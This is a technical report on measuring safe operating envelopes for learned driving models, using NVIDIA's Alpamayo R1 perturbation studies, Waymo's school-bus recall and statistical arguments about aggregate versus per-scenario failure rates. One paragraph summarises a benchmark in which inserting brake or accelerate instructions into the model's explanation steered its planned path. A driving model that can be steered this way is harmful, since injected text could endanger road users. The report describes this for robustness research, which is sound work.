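# Defining safe operating envelopes for learned driving models by scenario, failure onset and failure severity

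## Operating envelopes and how they are tested

The operating envelope of a learned driving model is the set of driving conditions in which tests show that the model's failures stay within stated limits of frequency and severity. A learned driving model is a neural network that turns sensor input, chiefly camera images, into a planned path or control commands for a vehicle. Engineers find its envelope by running the model on many recorded or simulated situations, degrading its input by known amounts, and noting how much degradation it takes for the plans to start going wrong and how far wrong they go. These results can differ between tasks such as keeping a lane and stopping at a traffic light, and when they do, a single limit for the whole model may suit neither task.

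Two 2026 studies by Priyadershi and Frtunikj provide numbers for much of this procedure. *Lost in Fog* degraded the camera input of Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, and measured the effect on the model's planned paths and written explanations. *When and How Severely* then sorted the results by kind of driving.

### Learned driving models

Older automated driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict how they will move, and plan a path around them, and engineers design the interfaces between these modules. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that end-to-end models drop those interfaces and use one jointly trained network to map raw sensor input to vehicle motion. Developers usually train such a network by imitation, adjusting it until its paths resemble the recorded paths of drivers.

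A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned driving model that takes camera images and produces both a written explanation and a planned path. Alpamayo R1 is a VLA with 10 billion parameters, the numerical weights learned in training. Encoders convert video from several cameras and a short record of the car's own motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes. According to NVIDIA's August 2026 overview of the model family, a backbone with 8 billion parameters then generates a brief explanation, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead." Another network, with about 2 billion parameters, takes in the backbone's internal record of the images and the explanation and generates a series of accelerations and curvatures that determine the path. A driver controls the same two quantities with the pedals and steering wheel, so a car could physically follow the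 path.

The limits within which this design works are not specified anywhere in it. An engineer can calculate the load at which a steel beam bends from its dimensions and material, but no comparable calculation exists for a network of this size. One reason, according to Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, is that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, and they use examples instead. The examples do not show where the limits are either, because a model can handle inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that closely resemble it.

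Outsiders often cannot inspect the training examples. KE:SAI's announcement of its openly documented driving model, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), notes that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo R1 and the code to run it, but not the 80,000 hours of training data or the training recipe. A model's size is also a poor guide to its competence. KE:SAI reports that its own 68-million-parameter model outscores both Alpamayo R1 and its successor in simulated driving, although this is a developer's claim about its own product. A VLA's written explanations do not make up for this missing information. Priyadershi and Frtunikj observed that Alpamayo R1 produces equally assured sentences on clean and badly degraded images.

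### The declared domain and the measured envelope

Anyone who puts an automated driving system on the road declares its operational design domain (ODD). *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to SAE J3016, an industry standard that defines the ODD as the conditions in which the maker intends the system to function safely. ISO 34503 supplies a taxonomy for writing the declaration. Such taxonomies sort the elements of a scene into stationary ones (road type, geography, permanent signs), transient ones (weather, light, traffic conditions) and moving ones such as pedestrians. Declarations can be very detailed. Ünal and colleagues extended part of the ISO taxonomy to 232 concepts, including 55 road markings and 12 weather conditions.

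A system should engage only inside its declared ODD. If it meets conditions outside the ODD, such as an unmarked road, it should refuse to engage or promptly begin a fallback, for example a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Regulators in many markets, including Germany's, require compliance with the ODD.

ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's function falls short although nothing is broken. For example, a working camera still delivers a poor image in dense fog, and a planner that works as designed may plan badly from that image. The standard organises the safety argument around the ODD. Priyadershi and Frtunikj read it as requiring the ODD to state the conditions in which the developer has validated the planner as safe. They map test results to the standard's clauses but call their use of it exploratory, and they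 say that automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLAs.

An ODD records the conditions a developer intended a model to handle, while an operating envelope records what tests found. The 2026 studies use the term ODD for both, as is common, but the two can differ. A model may fail in conditions the developer declared, such as dense fog at signal-controlled junctions, or drive acceptably in conditions that nobody declared. Dario and colleagues similarly distinguish the ODD from what they call the model scope, the inputs on which a given network is acceptably accurate. Their test case is an aircraft camera that looks for the runway, but the distinction does not depend on that application. An envelope is more useful than a model scope for deciding in advance where a car may go, because it is a set of conditions with an error rate attached rather than a collection of single inputs.

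People define ODDs by real-world conditions (rain, dusk, motorway), but a network's output depends on pixel values. Dario and colleagues note that boundaries between real-world conditions need not match boundaries in pixel values. A tester has to choose a change to the image to represent a condition such as "dense fog", and every result then depends on how well that change represents the real condition.

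### Onset and severity

Failure onset is the point, as conditions worsen, at which the model's performance becomes unacceptable. Suppose a car has to edge around a parked van. The planned path passes the van safely when the camera images are clear or slightly noisy. With more noise, the model can no longer locate the lane boundary to within centimetres, and the path begins to wander. The onset is the noise level at which the wandering exceeds what the tester accepts.

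Failure severity is how bad a failure is. In a hypothetical case, a car is stopped at a red light, and images degraded by noise lead the model to plan to drive on at 10 metres per second. The plan covers 6.4 seconds, so it ends 64 metres beyond the stop line. On an empty straight road, the same noise might shift the planned path by the width of a hand.

Failure onset and failure severity need to be measured separately, because a model may fail early but mildly in some kinds of driving and late but severely in others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report roughly this pattern.

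### What a test consists of

To put numbers on onset or severity a tester needs scenario classes, perturbations, a failure measure and a tolerance.

A scenario class is a group of driving situations that require the same kind of decision, such as lane keeping or stopping at a signal. Broad classes mix situations in which the model may fail for different reasons, while narrow classes contain too few clips for a stable average.

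A perturbation is a controlled degradation of the sensor input, such as added noise, fog or darkening. Testers can run the same clip with and without added fog, which they can't do with recordings made in real fog. The traffic, road and correct path stay the same, so a change in the model's plan comes from the change in the image.

The failure measure in the running studies is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned path and the path actually driven in the recording. In symbols, with p̂ₜ for the planned position at step t, pₜ for the recorded one, and T steps in all:

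ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

A path of three points shows the calculation. Positions are in metres, forward distance first and sideways distance second.

| Point | Recorded | Planned | Difference | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.0, 0.0) | (5.0, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (10.0, 0.0) | (10.4, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (15.0, 0.0) | (15.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences; for the second point, √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The ADE is (0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.6 metres.

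That average doesn't show how the error is spread across the points. A plan that matched the recording at the first two points and missed the third by 1.8 metres would also score 0.6. ADE also doesn't account for direction, so 0.6 metres towards an empty verge counts the same as 0.6 metres towards a cyclist. And a plan that differs from the recording isn't necessarily wrong, since two competent drivers will brake for the same light at slightly different moments.

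Published figures often use minADE₆, a more lenient variant of ADE in which the model produces six candidate paths and the tester scores only the one closest to the recording. NVIDIA reports a minADE₆ of 1.22 metres for Alpamayo R1 on a set of challenging samples, while Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured an ADE of 2.00 metres on clean recordings. These two figures can't be compared directly because both the scoring and the clips differ.

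The studies also measure the deviation between the path planned on clean images and the path planned on perturbed ones. This measure does not use the recording, and it serves for severity, while ADE serves for onset. Both are in metres, so the deviation is easily mistaken for an average distance. The formula in *Lost in Fog* takes a single norm over the whole path, so with 64 points a constant gap of half a metre between two plans gives √64 × 0.5 = 4 metres. The published results confirm that the figure is some kind of total rather than an average. The deviation averages about 10.2 metres across all perturbed runs (own arithmetic, from the published group means), but the clean and perturbed plans lie on average only 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the same recording, so the mean gap between them cannot exceed about 4.1 metres. *Lost in Fog* describes a deviation of more than 5 metres as enough to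 cross several lanes at motorway speed, but on this reading of the formula a steady gap of just over 0.6 metres would produce that figure.

The tolerance is the increase in error that the tester accepts before calling the result a failure. Priyadershi and Frtunikj set it at 15%, so a scenario class passes at a given noise level if its mean ADE there stays below 1.15 times its mean ADE on clean images. The highest noise level at which the class still passes is its onset threshold, written σ*. They describe the 15% as reasonable but arbitrary, and say that real deployment would need experts to review the hazards. Because the tolerance is a percentage, it allows the largest increase in error, in metres, for the classes in which the model was least accurate on clean images.

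### Open loop and closed loop

Testers can score a model's plans against a recording (open-loop testing) or let the model drive and observe what happens (closed-loop testing). Open-loop tests need few resources and are exactly repeatable, but the recorded events don't change in response to the model's plans. NVIDIA's tutorial for the later model Alpamayo 2 Super gives the example of a lane change: in an open-loop replay, the car in the next lane may continue along its recorded track when a real driver would have reacted.

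Closed-loop testing repeats a cycle in a simulator. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, reconstructs a scene from a real recording and renders what the cameras would show from the car's current position. The model plans a path, a controller moves the simulated car a short way along it, and the simulator renders the next images from the new position. Small errors can build up, because a car that has drifted half a metre makes its next plan from there, but they can also cancel out if that plan steers back.

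*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges the well-established finding that good open-loop results do not necessarily carry over to closed-loop driving. NVIDIA's scores illustrate how loosely the two are linked. In NVIDIA's overview, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super have almost the same open-loop error (minADE₆), at 0.916 and 0.911 metres. Their closed-loop AlpaSim scores are 1.37 ± 0.10 and 1.50 ± 0.13. The AlpaSim score is the average number of kilometres driven between events, where an event is a departure from the road or a close encounter with another road user. Alpamayo R1 scores 0.73, about half the distance of version 1.5, and its open-loop error is about a third larger.

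Closed-loop results need the same care. The original test of *Alpamayo-R1* compared the model with a version that gave no explanations, using 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The car left the road in 11% of scenes, down from 17% without explanations. The headline 25% reduction in close encounters is a fall from 4% to 3%, with margins of ±3 and ±2 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. The other vehicles followed their recorded tracks and did not react to the car, so the lane-change problem remains. NVIDIA also excluded any event in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, to avoid artefacts in the rendered images, and this may have removed some of the worst failures from the scores.

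### The design of the Alpamayo R1 studies

Both 2026 studies are open-loop and share one body of data. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took 1,996 recorded clips from the validation part of PhysicalAI-AV, a dataset that NVIDIA makes available to outside developers and that holds some 306,000 clips from 25 countries. On each clip Alpamayo R1 planned 64 waypoints at intervals of a tenth of a second, a path of 6.4 seconds. It did so once on the clean images and once under each of eight perturbations:

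- random noise added to every pixel, with a standard deviation σ of 10, 30, 50 or 70, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The authors liken σ = 10 to the ordinary noise of a camera chip and σ = 70 to the amplified grain of very low light;
- darkening to 0.4 times the original brightness, as on entering a tunnel, and brightening to 1.6 times, as in sun glare;
- synthetic fog at two densities, α = 0.3 for a light haze with about 500 metres of visibility and α = 0.7 for dense fog with about 100 metres.

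The authors applied each perturbation to all cameras at once and left the data on the car's own motion clean. Applying 8 perturbations to 1,996 clips gave 15,968 clip-perturbation pairs. For each pair, they recorded the path errors and any explanation change, meaning a difference of even one word between the model's written explanations on clean and perturbed input. They reset the random seed before each run so that identical images would produce identical output.

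For scale, the paper includes a crude baseline that assumes the car will continue in a straight line at its present speed. The baseline's ADE was 6.32 metres, against 2.00 for Alpamayo R1. This shows that the model is doing more than extrapolating but, as the paper points out, not how it compares with other learned models.

*When and How Severely* divides the clips into seven scenario classes and ranks them from simplest to most complex. The table keeps that order. The last column, calculated for this report, converts the 15% tolerance into metres.

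| Scenario class | Clips | Clean ADE (m) | Increase allowed at 15% (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 | 0.20 |
| Nudging right, around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 | 0.29 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 | 0.26 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 | 0.23 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 | 0.47 |
| Stopping at a signal | 302 | 2.47 | 0.37 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 | 0.32 |

Sample sizes vary widely. The second study treats the seven nudging clips as a pilot and advises caution with the 40 right turns. Left turns have no row. *Lost in Fog* counts 14 of them, presumably among the 438 clips that the second study labels "OTHER" and leaves out of the comparison by class.

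The unclassified clips make up 22% of the data and are harder than average for the model. The seven classes average 1.92 metres of clean ADE when weighted by clip count, and the whole set averages 2.00, so the unclassified clips must average about 2.27 (own arithmetic). Only right turns and signal stops are harder, and the unclassified clips have no envelope of their own.

*Lost in Fog* describes the classes as drawn from the model's own explanations on clean images, but *When and How Severely* takes them from the dataset's metadata. Both papers report exactly the same number of clips in each main class, so two independent sources of labels are unlikely. If the labels do come from the explanations, a clip that the model misjudged even on clean images may be in the wrong class. *Lost in Fog* also reports that vehicle following has the lowest clean error, at 1.75 metres, and uses this to argue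 that the model is most brittle where it performs best. But the table in *When and How Severely* gives lower clean errors for both lane keeping and passing.

### Limits of the data, and what has followed

The numbers come from one model and one dataset. The perturbations are synthetic and applied to each frame separately, whereas real fog and sensor faults persist and evolve from one frame to the next. The tests did not include dropped frames, delayed images or deliberately deceptive patterns. Because the tests are open-loop, they measure distances between paths, not collisions or departures from the road.

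Because the random seed was fixed, the results also do not show how far a plan would move under a different seed with no perturbation. One comparison suggests that influences other than the images can matter. *Lost in Fog* reran the model with and without explanations, and the mean ADE at σ = 30 with explanations on was 1.97 metres, against 2.07 in the main results. That difference is larger than the 0.07 metres of added error that the main results attribute to the noise.

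Priyadershi and Frtunikj disclose that they are NVIDIA employees testing an NVIDIA model on NVIDIA data. Much of what they publish is unflattering to the model, but they also conclude that a single noise limit is needlessly strict for several kinds of driving, which is convenient for a company that sells driving technology. They have kept the logs for individual clips internal. The weights and recordings are available, so an outside group could repeat the work, though none appears to have done so yet.

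The closest work is *VLADriveBench* (2026), although it measures something different, how much a model's written explanation steers its planned path. It tests Alpamayo R1 and version 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. Inserting an instruction to brake shortened the planned path, and inserting one to accelerate lengthened it. The effect was weaker in Alpamayo R1 than in version 1.5. According to the paper, this is probably because only version 1.5 had reinforcement learning that tied explanation to action. CARLA's artificial images differ from anything in Alpamayo's training data, and the paper treats its effect sizes as upper bounds. If the difference between versions is real, findings about explanation changes in Alpamayo R1 may not hold for version 1.5.

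NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo R1 "Alpamayo 1" in January 2026 and followed it with version 1.5, which is the same size. In August it released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and takes input from up to seven cameras. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call version 1.5 the obvious next model to test.

Cars will also run smaller models than the released ones. NVIDIA describes the released models as teachers that run in data centres, from which developers derive models for the vehicle, and it expects the first production cars with derived models around the turn of 2027. In the 2026 tests, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses how to fit reasoning models into a car's computer. Compression may change the onset of failure, its severity or both. Priyadershi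 and Frtunikj leave the robustness of compressed versions as an open question, so a developer would have to measure the envelope again on the model that goes into the car.

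## Why one aggregate figure can hide dangerous scenarios

A model's overall failure rate is an average over scenario classes, in which each class counts in proportion to how often the car meets it. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of all encounters, and the model fails in a fraction rᵢ of the encounters in that class, the overall rate R is

R = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) takes the shares from the operational profile, a software-testing term for how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The profile depends on where and when the car drives, so the overall rate can change while the model stays the same.

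Suppose a developer accepts at most 2 failures per 100,000 encounters. The model fails once per 100,000 ordinary encounters but 20 times per 100,000 encounters in one rarer class, which is ten times the limit. All rates in the table are per 100,000 encounters.

| Share of the rarer class | From ordinary encounters | From the rarer class | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
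| 5% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.00 | 2.90 |

The model passes when the rarer, more difficult encounters make up 2% or 5% of the total and fails when they make up 10%. An operator could cause that change just by extending the service into a district with more of them. At 2%, they already account for 29% of all failures, and their own failure rate could rise to 51 per 100,000 before the overall rate reached the limit.

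An aggregate figure can hide large differences in risk between roads. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Zhao and colleagues note that the profile of driving conditions also changes over time, for example because of new roads and roadworks, and they treat estimating it as an open problem.

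The aggregate noise limit for Alpamayo R1 is an average weighted by each scenario's share of the clips in the dataset, where signal stops make up 15% (own calculation). A city with more traffic lights would need different weights.

The scoring rule can also make an average look too good. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) studies car detectors that use lidar, a laser-ranging sensor. Its target limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts, averaged over frames, and a frame with no accepted detections scores zero. If the limit is 10%, a detector that accepts detections in only 9% of frames meets the target even if every accepted detection is wrong. The paper therefore also reports how many correct detections remain when a detector meets the target.

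### Waymo's crash record and the school buses

Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports a claim by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human-driven cars. The article doesn't include the mileage, the names of the analysts or the results for milder crashes, so it gives no basis for judging the margin of error.

That margin matters because severe crashes are rare. Koopman and Widen put the US average at about one death per 74 million miles, and they expect comparisons of minor crashes to become reliable long before comparisons of deaths. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,477 automated-driving crashes reported to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Only a very small fraction of them involved severe injuries.

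A crash comparison cannot show how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, however large the margin. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports that Waymo cars were driving past such buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

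Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December 2025. dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that the remedy was a software update, which Waymo said it had already completed on all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after that date. On 6 November 2026, it opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

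According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. A crash rate divides crashes by miles driven. A car that illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody adds miles but no crashes, so the pass very slightly lowers the rate. Whether a pass ends in a collision depends largely on whether a child steps out at that moment. If a child did so in one pass out of every thousand, 25 passes would have only a 2.5% chance of producing a collision. A tester who counts illegal passes per school-bus encounter would detect the behaviour much sooner. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, the assessor chooses what counts as a "failure", which can be a crash, a near miss or any other event of interest.

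The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* says the company will answer NHTSA's questions and favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

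NHTSA has opened a recall query but has not concluded that the update failed. Most incidents came after the update, but nearly a year passed between the update and the query, so the number of incidents could have grown even if the rate per bus encounter fell. Waymo's statement about citations is also limited evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Counts of violations and bus encounters before and after the update would resolve most of this uncertainty.

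The driving software may not be the only cause of failures. Head Topics describes a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote human agent had mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. An envelope measured on the driving model alone would miss that failure.

### An average effect that may conceal opposite effects

Averages can also mislead developers who use them to judge a safety measure. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested whether six ordinary image filters protect Alpamayo R1 from degraded input. The filters were a bilateral filter (which is designed to smooth noise but keep edges sharp), Gaussian blur and median filtering at two strengths each, and JPEG compression.

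Without a filter, the deviation from the clean-image plan, summed over the whole path, averaged about 22 metres across the four reported perturbations. The filters reduced this average by 0.3 to 0.7 metres, and no reduction was statistically significant after correction for testing six filters. A developer who saw only these averages would conclude that filtering does almost nothing.

When Priyadershi and Frtunikj grouped the cases by severity, they found that filtering reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres where it had been above 30 metres, but increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10. They suggest that smoothing makes a nearly clean image look unlike the training data. Because mild degradation is far more common in practice, they advise against filtering every image and propose filters that switch on only when the degradation is severe.

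Regression to the mean could also explain this result, but the study does not test for it. It sorted the cases by their deviation without a filter and then measured them again with one. Cases at the extremes of one measurement tend to lie closer to the average on the next. The fixed random seed does not prevent this, because any filter changes the pixels, and a small change in pixels can lead the model to produce a different plan, which may be better or worse.

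To estimate roughly how large the effect could be, we can assume that the filters do nothing. If the average deviation is m and the correlation between the two measurements is ρ, a group that first averaged x should next average about m + ρ(x − m). This example uses m = 22 and ρ = 0.6, with first averages of 50 metres for the severe group and 5 metres for the mild group. Those group averages are guesses, but they fit the spread of deviations published in *When and How Severely*.

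| Group | Without filter (m) | Expected on remeasurement (m) | Expected change (m) | Reported change (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 38.8 | −11.2 | −9.8 |
| Mild | 5 | 11.8 | +6.8 | +7.9 |

By this report's own calculation, one plausible correlation roughly reproduces both reported changes. Nobody has published the actual correlation, but *When and How Severely* reports a stability coefficient of 0.35 for a clip's fragility across different perturbations. Two runs that share both clip and perturbation and differ only in a light filter should agree more closely than that.

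The filter test seems to have used cases that were worse than average. At a noise level of σ = 70, the unfiltered deviation in the test is 23.7 metres, while other figures in *Lost in Fog* imply about 16.3 metres for all clips (own arithmetic). If the researchers picked these cases because they had gone badly, regression to the mean could also explain some of the filter's small average benefit.

A better test would sort the clips using one run and measure the filters on another run with a different seed. It would also include a placebo, such as a change to the image too slight to remove any noise. If the placebo appeared to help the severe cases and harm the mild ones by similar amounts, there would be no reason to build the adaptive filter. Until someone runs such a test, the figures of 9.8 and 7.9 metres are weak evidence that the filters have any effect.

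This problem arises when testers group cases by their results. Assigning clips to classes such as lane keeping or signal stops before adding any noise avoids it, but picking out the worst class afterwards brings some of it back, especially if that class is small.

### The argument over net risk

Net risk is the total harm that automated cars cause compared with the harm that human drivers would have caused. Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars should reduce net risk, but they say this is not enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but everyone still harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect the public to reject this, particularly when the added risk falls on a vulnerable group or when a design change could have prevented the deaths at reasonable cost.

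The law does not offset harms in this way either. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide." Courts ask whether the driving was negligent in the particular case. NHTSA's main tool is the recall, which usually concerns one specific defect, as the school-bus recall did. Banning a vehicle for its overall crash rate would be a large departure from past practice.

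Koopman and Widen also doubt that early net-risk figures measure how well the software drives. A new robotaxi in fair weather has an easier task than the average human driver, who has an older car and sometimes drives in snow. Better equipment can also hide worse driving. If every automated car has automatic emergency braking and many human-driven cars do not, the automated fleet may have fewer crashes even though turning the software on makes each car less safe. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis in which Noah Goodall estimated that early adopters of one driver-assistance feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment.

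Cars that share software can also fail together, which undermines forecasts that treat failures as independent. Koopman and Widen gave a large power cut as an example in 2024. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars stalled at dead traffic lights. Head Topics reports that staff retrieved at least 63 of them by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Delaying an ambulance or fire engine can lead to deaths that don't appear in the robotaxi's crash count.

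The case for aggregate figures is based on the total number of people hurt. Koopman and Widen report the argument, made in a 2017 RAND study, that automated cars should be deployed once they are even 10% safer than human drivers, because waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to more deaths. Separate limits for each class of encounter can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose model A fails 2 times per 100,000 encounters in every class, while model B fails 0.5 times in ordinary encounters and 3 times in a class that makes up 2% of encounters. If the limit is 2 in every class, only A passes. But B's overall rate is 0.55, so replacing it with A would nearly quadruple the number of failures.

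Focusing on individual scenarios can also waste effort. Zhao and colleagues cite an old IBM study in which over 60% of software faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that appears every week.

Their model shows when scenario-by-scenario testing finds faults faster. Suppose there are 1,000 tests to divide among ten classes, and a fault affects 1% of situations in only one class. Dividing the tests equally gives that class 100 tests and a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the tests are sampled from ordinary driving instead, a class that makes up 2% of driving gets 20 tests and an 18% chance, while a class that makes up 40% gets 400 tests and a 98% chance (own arithmetic). Equal division is therefore more likely to find the fault only when the affected class makes up less than a tenth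 of driving.

The disagreement is about whether fewer injuries in one group can compensate for more in another. People who accept that trade-off still need the rate for each class, because the overall rate in a new city depends on those rates. Without the total, people who reject the trade-off may choose model A. A developer therefore has reason to report both, if there is enough data.

### What splitting costs

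The amount of data needed follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

To show that the overall failure rate is below 2 per 100,000 encounters, a tester needs 150,000 encounters without a failure. Showing the same for each of ten classes takes 150,000 in every class, or 1.5 million in all. If the encounters come from ordinary driving, a class that makes up 2% of them reaches 150,000 only after 7.5 million encounters in total. If the tester instead splits the original 150,000 equally, each class gets 15,000, which can only show that its failure rate is below 20 per 100,000.

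Ten separate 95% bounds leave up to a 50% chance that at least one is wrong. Making all ten hold together with 95% confidence raises the requirement from 150,000 to about 265,000 encounters per class. Even a model with a true rate of 1 failure per 100,000 encounters, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the 150,000-encounter test, which allows no failures.

The Alpamayo clips are far too few for claims of this kind. If the model had failed on none of the 475 vehicle-following clips, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.6%, or about 630 per 100,000. With no failures, the bound would be about 7% for the 40 right turns and 35% for the seven nudging clips (calculated exactly, because the shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials).

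The trials must also be independent. Patel and Jung used two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, to test whether a detector that met its target in one condition, such as clear weather, still met it in another, such as rain. When they counted each frame as a trial, they found some cases in which the target no longer held at long range or in rain. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so they also counted each continuous recording as a single trial. Neither dataset then had enough recordings to show that any target was met, and they could not demonstrate a failure under any change of condition either. The result was "not determined", which a safety case should not treat as a pass.

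### Partial pooling

Between one overall rate and ten separate ones lies partial pooling, in which each class borrows evidence from the others. The estimate for a class mixes its own failure rate with the average across classes, and its own data count for more as they accumulate. A common formula is

estimate = (k + c × m) / (n + c)

Here k is the number of failures in n encounters, m is the average failure rate across classes, and c is the weight given to that average, expressed as a number of encounters. Analysts usually estimate c from the data, and it is smaller when the classes differ more. In the table, m is 1 per 100,000, c is 100,000, and rates are per 100,000 encounters.

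| Class | Encounters | Failures | Own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500,000 | 25 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Rare, no failures | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Rare, one failure | 3,000 | 1 | 33 | 1.9 |

Pooling changes the estimate for the common class only slightly. For the rare class, it avoids estimating zero risk when no events have occurred, or a rate of 33 per 100,000 from a single event. But it can also hide a dangerous rate. Suppose the true rate in the rare class is 20 per 100,000, as in the example at the start of this section. After 3,000 encounters, the pooled estimate would average about 1.6 per 100,000, which is below the limit of 2.

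With no failures in 3,000 encounters, the rule of three gives the rare class an upper bound of 100 failures per 100,000 encounters. Under a standard statistical model for the formula above, the pooled bound is 2.9 per 100,000, and nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the rare class resembles the others. Zhao and colleagues warn that estimates of this type, which combine data with prior beliefs, are sensitive to how the analyst expresses those beliefs. They point to conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only partial prior knowledge and uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it.

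Pooling results across scenario classes is easiest to defend when the classes share a likely cause of failure, such as lane-keeping scenarios that all depend on seeing the lane markings. Stopping for a school bus depends on recognising flashing lights and a stop arm and then remaining stopped, so a model's good record in ordinary traffic is poor evidence that it will handle a school bus correctly.

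## Measuring how severe the failures are

A failure rate counts every failure equally, and two very different sets of failures can have the same average severity. Suppose a model plans badly ten times in fog and ten times in glare. In fog, all ten paths are off by 20 metres. In glare, nine are off by 10 metres and one is off by 110. Both averages are 20 metres, but only glare led to an extreme failure. Testers need to look at the whole distribution of failure sizes to find out how bad failures get.

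Priyadershi and Frtunikj make this argument with two of the perturbations they applied to Alpamayo R1. When the model's explanation changed, its plan deviated from the clean-image plan by an average of 23.3 metres under the strongest noise and 21.0 metres under brightening. They sorted the deviations into six severity bands, and the top two held 7.5% of the noise cases, compared with 4.9% of the brightening cases.

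The small difference between the two averages accounts for most of the gap. If the deviations followed an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and falls by the same proportion with every further metre, 4.9% of cases would lie above 63 metres with a mean of 21.0 metres, and 6.6% would with a mean of 23.3 metres. The remaining 0.9 percentage points are about one standard error for the roughly 1,050 noise cases, so they could easily be chance (own arithmetic). Testers still have good reason to look at the distribution, but these two conditions are weak evidence for doing so.

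### How the study built its six bands

Priyadershi and Frtunikj kept only the clip-perturbation pairs in which the explanation changed, 5,443 of 15,968, and fitted Gaussian mixtures to the deviations. A Gaussian mixture describes data as a sum of overlapping bell curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the cases. Software adjusts these values to make the observed data as probable as possible.

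Adding a curve never makes the best fit worse, so the tester needs a rule for when to stop. The study used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which *Parsimonious Mixtures of Skewed Bilinear Factor Analyzers* (2026) defines as

BIC = −2ℓ + p × ln N

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the data's probability under the best fit), p is the number of adjustable parameters, and N is the number of observations. Lower values are better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with complexity. Each extra bell curve adds three parameters, which for 5,443 pairs raises the second term by 3 × ln 5,443, or about 25.8 points. To offset that increase, the log-likelihood has to rise by 12.9, an average of only 0.0024 per pair (own arithmetic).

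BIC was lowest with six curves, and these became the severity bands.

| Band | Study's description | Share of cases | Mean deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Near-stop; minor wobble | 35% | 5.3 |
| C1 | Creep; noticeable drift | 31% | 16.0 |
| C2 | Follow-adjustment | 17% | 29.4 |
| C3 | Moderate manoeuvre | 11% | 47.2 |
| C4 | Hard manoeuvre | 4% | 76.0 |
| C5 | Emergency | 1% | 124.2 |

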